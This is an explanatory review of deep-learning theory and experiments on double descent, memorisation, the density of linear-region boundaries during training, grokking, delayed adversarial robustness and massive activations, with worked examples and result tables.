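In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) averaged the class probabilities of up to 64 convolutional networks trained separately on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. Test error rose between widths 8 and 10 for single networks, but averaging 32 or more networks made it fall over that range and removed the peak. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks reduced the peak in test loss but did not remove it.

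Cheng and Spiegel saw a larger effect when they replaced ordinary training with a method that adds random noise to every step and favours typical weights. With random labels, the average of eight such runs had a test loss of 2.303 at width 14, the same as a uniform guess among ten classes. Single networks trained in the ordinary way averaged 8.659 because they were often confidently wrong. This comparison changes the training method as well as adding averaging, so it is weaker evidence about fragments. Cheng and Spiegel did not map regions of any kind in either experiment. Their results fit the idea that unstable fragments cause much of the peak, but averaging would also cancel other differences between runs.

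### Gentle slopes and bad predictions

In the width experiments, slopes and test error both fell once the networks were wide enough to fit their training data. To test whether the two can vary independently, Gamba and colleagues changed 80% of the labels in only 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes.

As the networks widened past the interpolation threshold, the loss became flatter around both clean and mislabelled images. Test error on the untouched classes fell for a second time, as in ordinary double descent. It did not fall again on the corrupted classes. Most of their training labels were wrong, so extending each label smoothly to nearby images mostly spread errors.

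In a second test, all the CIFAR-10 labels were random. The slope of the loss still peaked near the interpolation threshold and then fell as the networks got wider, but every network predicted at about chance level. A gentle slope therefore shows that the network extends its training labels smoothly, which helps when most of them are right, but it doesn't imply good predictions.

These results suggest why wide networks can improve despite fitting 20% wrong labels. Networks near the threshold make some wrong predictions even around clean images. Wider networks predict correctly around clean images and wrongly around mislabelled ones, and there are four times as many clean images. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that a direct test would check whether wrong predictions concentrate among test images close to mislabelled training images, but they did not run it.

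### Memorised samples in denoisers

A network can also memorise examples that contain no errors, and a simple model shows that this doesn't require steep slopes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, studied denoisers, which try to recover an original image from a copy with random noise added. Diffusion models generate images by denoising repeatedly, so if the denoiser has memorised its training images, the model reproduces them.

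One theoretical result covers a network with one hidden layer, no thresholds and at least as many neurons as training samples. It assumes every pair of samples points in partly opposite directions from the origin. Under these conditions, the training loss provably has a local minimum at which each sample has its own neuron. The neuron for sample x has input and output weights both equal to rx, for some number r.

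Near x, only that neuron is on. For an input y, the network's output is r²(x · y)x, which always points along x. Moving y at right angles to x doesn't change the output at all. Substituting the paper's value for r gives the slope along x:

slope = (‖x‖² − nλ) / (‖x‖² + σ²)

Here n is the number of samples, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. The slope is always below 1. For a sample at distance 1 from the origin, with σ = 0.2 and no penalty, it is about 0.96. The memorising network is therefore less steep than a network that has learned nothing about the data and just copies its input, which would have a slope of 1 in every direction.

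The nearest region boundary may still be close to a sample x. The neuron for another sample switches on where the angle between the input and that sample falls below 90 degrees. If all samples are at distance 1 from the origin, the distance from x to this boundary equals the absolute value of the cosine between the two samples. Five samples spread as evenly as possible have cosines of −0.25, so the nearest boundary is 0.25 away. With cosines closer to zero, the boundaries would be closer, but the slope at each sample would stay below 1. The distance to a boundary depends on how the samples are arranged and does not indicate how steep the function is.

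The assumption about directions is restrictive because in d dimensions, at most d + 1 samples can all point partly away from one another. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training finds this minimum. But in experiments with five photographs of faces, several training methods stored the faces in separate neurons. When the samples overlapped in direction, the network stored a processed version of them.

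Zhang and colleagues found related behaviour in large diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion. Near a memorised image, the output could change noticeably in only a few directions, and the memorised image dominated those directions. Having few such directions doesn't by itself limit how steeply the output changes along them. Zhang and colleagues call the models' internal activity "spiky", meaning that a few neurons respond very strongly, not that the output changes abruptly.

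When a denoiser memorises an image, its training target is the original image, which contains no error, unlike a wrong label. Training also adds noise to that image many times with the same target each time, which rewards flat surroundings. A classifier trained without augmentation is fitted to each mislabelled image only at a single point. The denoiser therefore shows that memorised points need not have steep surroundings, but it doesn't show how a classifier will behave around a wrong label.

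Curvature does not reliably identify individual memorised samples in diffusion models either. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, as a model began to memorise, the curvature of the loss at training images diverged from that at validation images. However, the curvature at a single image did not reflect the number of copies of that image.

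## Region density around the data during training

Most of the image experiments examined networks after training had ended. Humayun and colleagues instead tracked the density of region boundaries around data points during training, and kept training long after the networks had fitted their data. The density rose while the networks were fitting the training set and fell much later. Region boundaries can therefore crowd around training data temporarily, and a map of the regions may look very different depending on when training stops.

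### Counting boundaries with a small frame

Humayun and colleagues call their measure local complexity. For an input x, they estimate it in four steps:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another and step a distance r from x both ways along each. This gives a frame with 2P corners.
2. Compute the sums of the first-layer neurons at every corner. Count each neuron that is on at some corners and off at others.
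3. Pass the corners through the layer, treat the outputs as the corners of a new frame, and repeat the count in the next layer.
4. Add up the counts from all the layers.

They usually set r to 0.005 and P to 25, which gives 50 corners. For a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they reduced r to 0.0001. They averaged the results over about 1,000 training images and at least as many test images and random inputs.

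In the network with the bent boundary, a frame around the point (0.6, 0.6) with r = 0.3 along the two axes has corners at (0.9, 0.6), (0.3, 0.6), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.3). Both first-layer neurons are on at all four. The second-layer neuron has a threshold of 1 and receives 1.5, 0.9, 1.5 and 0.9, so it is on at two corners and off at the other two, and the local complexity is 1. With r = 0.15, it receives 1.35 or 1.05 at every corner, so the local complexity is 0. The frame misses the boundary, which is only 0.14 from the center, because no corner lies in the direction of the boundary's nearest point.

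This matters more when the input has many dimensions. In 784 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to the shortest route to any particular boundary. Even the best of 25 directions typically has only about 8% of its length along that route, so a frame with r = 0.005 detects only boundaries within about 0.0004 of an image.

The frame can also become distorted in deeper layers. If a boundary cuts the frame, the layer folds it, and the corners may no longer mark its outer edge. Suppose a frame on a single input runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and passes through the wide tent. The tent outputs 0.5 at both corners, so a later neuron with threshold 0.7 is off at both. But the tent reaches 1 between them, so the neuron switches on and off again without being counted.

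Humayun and colleagues measured this distortion in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. It grew almost exponentially with depth for large frames but stayed low for r up to 0.014. They also compared their estimates with exact region counts from SplineCam, a program that maps the regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. For a network with three layers of 200 neurons, both measures fell, rose and fell again during training, which supports the shape of the estimated curves more than their exact values.

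### Fall, rise and second fall

The main example is a network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. Each step used 200 images, so the network saw every image about 20,000 times. Humayun and colleagues describe three phases:

- **First descent.** Local complexity falls soon after training begins. This phase depends on the starting weights and disappears if they are much larger than usual.
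- **Ascent.** Local complexity rises around training and test images, generally until the network has fitted its training data. It can rise higher around the training images.
- **Second descent.** After about 10,000 steps, local complexity falls around training images, test images and random inputs.

The team used SplineCam to locate the region boundaries on squares that passed through three training images. During the second descent, these boundaries gathered along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and left larger regions around the images. The team calls this region migration.

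A related network started with weights eight times the usual size. After 95,381 training steps, two squares near its decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions. Two squares of the same area farther from the boundary contained 33,273 and 32,018, about a third as many on average.

These counts show that the partition was uneven late in training, but not whether the total number of regions had changed. Local complexity also fell at random inputs, which could mean that the network had fewer regions overall or that its boundaries had collected where random inputs rarely fall. Humayun and colleagues favour the second explanation. They point out that a classifier needs to bend mainly where the class changes, which would explain where the boundaries go, but they have no explanation for why the boundaries move so late.

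During the ascent, boundaries gathered more densely around training images than around test images, which partly supports the crowding intuition. But all of the labels were correct, so the crowding was not a sign of noise. It was also compatible with good test accuracy, which hardly changed when the boundaries later moved away from the data. In the MNIST networks, test accuracy had already peaked during the first descent, and in convolutional networks it peaked during the ascent and then held steady.

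Hanin and Rolnick found that region counts stayed roughly constant during training. This is compatible with these results because their MNIST runs were short and counts along whole lines can miss local changes.

### Grokking and delayed robustness

In grokking, a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers first reported this in 2022, in small transformers learning modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right, but did poorly on new examples for thousands more steps before improving sharply.

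Ordinary image classifiers rarely show this delay in test accuracy. Humayun and colleagues found a similar delay in accuracy on adversarial examples, images slightly changed to make the network fail. They created these with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the loss while keeping every change below a fixed limit. They call the late improvement delayed robustness.

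A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist these attacks after about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. The same delay appeared in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Region migration also accompanied the delay in ordinary generalisation when networks had large starting weights or were trained on modular addition. In all the experiments, the second descent began before the late improvement.

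Humayun and colleagues conclude that region migration causes grokking. The order of events is consistent with this, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Long training also changes the size of the weights and the network's confidence, either of which could affect both robustness and the density of boundaries. To isolate the effect of migration, an experiment would have to move the boundaries without changing the slopes or the confidence.

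### More random labels, a longer ascent

In the same study, Humayun and colleagues tested memorisation directly by giving MNIST images random labels and varying the number of images from 1,000 to 60,000. With more labels to memorise, the ascent lasted longer and region migration began later. With true labels, increasing the training set over the same range made migration begin earlier.

This contrast is good evidence that noise changes how the regions develop, since adding examples shortened the process when they had a learnable pattern and prolonged it when they didn't. However, the ascent generally lasts until the network has fitted its data, and random labels take longer to fit, so the delay may only reflect that extra time. Measuring each run from the step at which it first fitted all its labels would separate the two explanations.

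The conclusion also concerns timing, and the team does not claim that random labels raised the peak. The delay appeared around test images as well as training images. Every label in these runs was random, so the team could not compare correctly labelled images with mislabelled ones in the same network. In a run with 20% false labels, measuring local complexity separately around correctly labelled and mislabelled images would test whether boundaries gather around the errors.

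Memorisation delayed the movement of region boundaries away from the training data but didn't necessarily prevent it. If the boundaries eventually move away even when the labels are random, large regions around the training data cannot guarantee good predictions, because a network trained only on random labels can do no better than chance on new images.

### Depth, width and the number of neurons

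Humayun and colleagues also varied the depth of their MNIST networks while keeping the width at 200. In one set of runs, deeper networks reached a higher peak in local complexity during the ascent. In another set, they report in their appendix, the peak became less sharp with depth, although in convolutional networks it became higher. The two sets may differ because of their starting weights, since the first appears to have used the enlarged weights that induce grokking.

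Even the higher peaks are weak evidence about the effect of depth, because the deeper network also has more neurons. Its five layers of 200 contain 1,000 neurons, compared with 400 in the two-layer network. Local complexity counts the neurons that switch within the frame, so if the same share switched in both networks, the deeper network's local complexity would be two and a half times as high.

A fairer test would arrange 800 neurons as two layers of 400, four of 200 or eight of 100. The number of neurons would explain the original result if all three networks had equal peaks, but the arrangement would matter if the peak still rose with depth. Hanin and Rolnick's average-case theory predicts similar region counts for all three networks before training, but it does not cover the ascent.

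The number of neurons is probably not the whole explanation. In networks with three layers, the peak number of boundaries around training images rose as the width increased from 20 to 1,000, then fell at 2,000. Humayun and colleagues suggest that extra width may act as regularisation, a pressure towards simpler functions.

### The batch-normalisation exception

Networks with batch normalisation did not follow the usual pattern. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network and otherwise trained as before, local complexity was higher, the first descent disappeared, the later fall was smaller, and delayed robustness did not appear. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity around test images rose throughout training.

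They explain this with the average squared distance between a neuron's boundary and the examples in a batch, as measured in the space of that layer's inputs. If the neuron's sum has mean m and variance s² over the batch, and its weights have length ‖w‖, a boundary at threshold b has an average squared distance of

(s² + (m − b)²) / ‖w‖²

The average squared distance from a batch's points to a neuron's boundary is smallest when the threshold b equals m, the batch average of the neuron's weighted sums. Batch normalisation sets b to m by subtracting that average. For example, if the sums are 2, 4 and 6 and the weight vector has norm ‖w‖ = 1, a threshold of 4 gives an average squared distance of 8/3, while a threshold of 0 gives 56/3. Subtracting the average therefore moves boundaries towards the data, but the learned shift that follows can move them away again.

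Most high-performing image classifiers use batch normalisation. If it largely prevents region migration, then good test accuracy doesn't require sparse boundaries around the data.

### Local complexity with random thresholds

To explain these findings mathematically, Patel and Montúfar defined local complexity differently. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every threshold. They measure the expected amount of region boundary in a tiny ball around an input, divide it by the ball's volume, and average the result over the data. For one-dimensional inputs, this is the expected number of breakpoints per unit of length, and for two-dimensional inputs, it is the expected length of boundary per unit of area.

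The noise makes the measure easier to calculate because a boundary no longer has one exact position. Patel and Montúfar show that local complexity is approximately

sum over neurons of the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ × ρ(z(x)) × open(x)

Here z(x) is a neuron's weighted sum, and ‖∇z(x)‖ is how steeply it changes with the input. The factor ρ is the probability density of the noisy threshold at the value z(x), so it is large when the neuron is close to switching. The last factor is 1 if the neuron has an open path to the output and 0 otherwise.

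For a single neuron that computes max(0, wx − b) and has output weight v, the expected density of breakpoints at x is |w| × ρ(wx). The following table uses σ = 0.05 and two versions of the neuron, one with w = 1, b = 1 and v = 1, and the other with w = 10, b = 10 and v = 0.1.

| Input x | Density, first version | Density, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 79.8 |
| 1.01 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| 1.05 | 4.8 | practically 0 |
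| 1.1 | 1.1 | practically 0 |

Before the noise is added, both versions compute the same function, with one breakpoint at x = 1. The same threshold noise moves the breakpoint only a tenth as far in the second version as in the first, so the second has a higher density within about 0.01 of x = 1 and a lower density farther away. In both versions, the density adds up to one breakpoint over the whole line. If the data are spread evenly from 0 to 2, both have a local complexity of about 0.5. If all the data lie close to x = 1.05, the first has a local complexity of about 4.8 and the second almost zero.

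This measure therefore depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself. Like the frame count, it ignores the output weight v, so it doesn't reflect how sharply the slope changes. The frame count covers boundaries within a roughly fixed distance in the input space, whereas the formula covers neurons that a small change of threshold would switch on or off.

### Density, slopes and the size of the weights

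Patel and Montúfar connect local complexity with what they call total variation, the average steepness of the network's output over the data. The argument has three steps:

1. The steepness of the output at x is at most the combined steepness of the neurons in any one layer, multiplied by C, the steepest slope of the part of the network that follows that layer.
2. Adding this up over L layers shows that L times the average output slope is at most the largest C times the average combined steepness of all the neurons.
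3. Local complexity is the same sum of neuron slopes weighted by threshold density, so a low local complexity limits the sum. Correction terms cover neurons far from their thresholds and neurons without an open path.

The result has roughly this form, where c is a constant that depends on the threshold noise:

average output slope ≤ (largest C / (L × c)) × (local complexity + corrections)

Low density implies gentle slopes only if the largest C does not grow too much. To test the relationship, Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images. When the starting weights were twice the standard size, local complexity and average slope both fell late in training while adversarial accuracy rose. With standard starting weights, local complexity still fell and adversarial accuracy still rose, but the average slope sometimes increased. Their estimates suggest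 that C had grown, so the bound still held but constrained the slope only weakly.

A network can therefore have both fewer boundaries around its data and steeper outputs. Robustness rose along with the average slope, which suggests that a network can become more robust without its slopes becoming gentler. For example, if the outputs for different classes move farther apart, an attack has to change them by more.

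For networks with one input, Patel and Montúfar prove a direct link to adversarial examples. Suppose the output at a point exceeds γ, so an attack must lower it by more than γ to change the predicted class. If the data density is at least p everywhere within a distance ε of the point, and the average slope is at most pγ, then no adversarial example exists within that distance. With γ = 2 and p = 0.1, an average slope of 0.2 is low enough. Image classifiers have hundreds of inputs or more, so this result doesn't cover them.

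Another bound relates local complexity to the size of the weights. A neuron's sum cannot be steeper than the product of the stretching factors of the layers before it, so small weights limit the density of boundaries. For a network with L layers, the bound grows like the Lth power of the overall weight size. Patel and Montúfar state the bound in terms of the smallest weights that could represent the same function. Applying the argument to the network's actual weights is safer, because the two versions of the single neuron compute the same function but can have very different local complexities.

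The evidence on penalising large weights is mixed. In networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, Patel and Montúfar found that a stronger penalty usually made local complexity drop earlier and end lower. Humayun and colleagues found that a strong penalty lowered the peak but could delay or remove the second descent. In some of their runs, a penalty made migration begin earlier.

Patel and Montúfar prove theorems that connect density with slopes, the size of the weights and the number of directions in which a network's internal features vary. They expect networks with simple regions to generalise well, but leave a bound on the gap between training and test error to future work. None of their theorems shows that small regions around the data cause bad predictions.

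### The linear mapping number

The networks in many grokking studies use smooth neurons, so they have no exact linear regions. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, proposed a related measure that works for any function. Their linear mapping number estimates how many separate linear functions would be needed to describe a network's behaviour on a set of samples:

1. Take two samples and move between them in a straight line, recording the network's outputs at 21 evenly spaced points.
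2. Measure how close each output is to a straight-line function of position, using the squared correlation r². Average over the outputs to get a score between 0 and 1.
3. Put the scores for all pairs in a table, with 1 for each sample paired with itself.
4. Compute the table's eigenvalues, take their absolute values and divide them by their total, so that they add up to 1.
5. Treat the resulting shares as probabilities pᵢ. The linear mapping number is 2 raised to the power −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

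Suppose four samples form two pairs, with a score of 1 within each pair and 0 between samples in different pairs. The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the shares are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The exponent is then 1, so the linear mapping number is 2. If every score were 1, the linear mapping number would be 1.

The measure differs from both region counts and absolute deviation. Along a path where the output rises steadily with many tiny wiggles, r² is close to 1, so hundreds of regions can count as almost one mapping. Because r² ignores scale, a symmetrical peak in the middle of a path scores 0 whether its height is 1 or 0.01, although the absolute deviations differ a hundredfold.

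Liu and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, on combining permutations and on comparing binary digits. After the networks memorised the training examples, the linear mapping number fell steadily until they also solved the test examples. During this period, the number was almost linearly related to test loss, while the overall size of the weights was not. On the binary-digit task, the number rose from about 15 to about 20 after the network generalised, then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network briefly treated the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) as separate cases, which would need four mappings per digit instead of three.

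These results suggest that the function became simpler before generalisation appeared. However, they come from clean, artificial tasks, and the choice of layer matters. The linear mapping number was informative when Liu and colleagues measured the mapping from the first hidden layer to the output, but it levelled off soon after memorisation when they started from the layer before or after. A low number also does not guarantee good predictions, because an untrained network was nearly linear too.

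### Replications and a possible mechanism

Patel and Montúfar later saw the second descent on MNIST with their own measure. They found similar trends on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, although their fully connected networks performed poorly on those two datasets.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest replication in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They used the frame method on fully connected networks with shortcuts, a ResNet18, vision transformers and language models, and again found that local complexity fell as robustness rose. They tested robustness with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. This is a stronger test than a single attack that follows the slope of the loss, which can fail just because a very confident network has tiny slopes. The effect also appeared in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales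 the values within each example. They left out batch normalisation because of the earlier results.

In Pythia, a family of language models trained on a large text collection, region density around the data fell relatively early in training, with little of the delay seen in small image experiments. Fahradyan and colleagues attribute this to the much larger training set.

Late in training, a few of the values inside a network can grow far larger than the rest, and the team also proposes that these massive activations push examples away from the boundaries. Suppose a neuron's sum is 0.6a + 0.8b, its threshold is 0, and an example has a = 1 and b = −0.7. The sum is 0.04, and because the weights have length 1, the boundary is 0.04 away in the space of that layer's inputs. If a grows to 100, the distance grows to about 59. The team's theorem assumes that every neuron puts enough weight on the large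 value, which may not be true in real networks.

A test of this idea compared zeroing the largest activations in trained networks with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen ones. Consistency is the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
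| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Shakespeare language model | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The experiment changed the activations directly, so it is good evidence that they affect local complexity. It is weaker evidence that the extra boundaries made the networks fragile, because removing the largest activations also cut accuracy sharply, and a damaged network could become easier to attack for other reasons. None of these networks was trained on deliberately corrupted labels, so the results don't show how massive activations affect the regions around memorised errors.

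### Doubts about grokking on MNIST

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, question one of the setups for studying grokking, in which experimenters delay generalisation on MNIST by enlarging the starting weights more than fourfold and training on only 1,000 images. Humayun and colleagues used a version of this setup, with starting weights eight times the usual size, for one of their demonstrations.

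Chou and colleagues split such a network into its final linear layer and everything before it. At regular points in training, they fitted a new linear layer to the network's internal features to measure how useful those features were. Before test accuracy improved, the features were getting worse and the original final layer was overfitting the training images. Test accuracy eventually reached only about 80%, which is low for MNIST. Using standard starting weights and the full training set removed the delay in test accuracy, so they conclude that the training setup had caused it.

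The criticism applies to delayed generalisation on MNIST, but it doesn't account for delayed robustness, which Humayun and colleagues also found with standard starting weights. Chou and colleagues did not measure how region boundaries moved.

In experiments on networks trained with noisy labels, whose test error rose and later fell during training, a new final layer fitted to the same features predicted the true labels better than the original one. Replacing the final layer leaves the activation regions unchanged because that layer contains no ReLUs. Some of the damage from label noise was therefore in how the network combined its features, and a map of the regions would not show whether that damage had been repaired.
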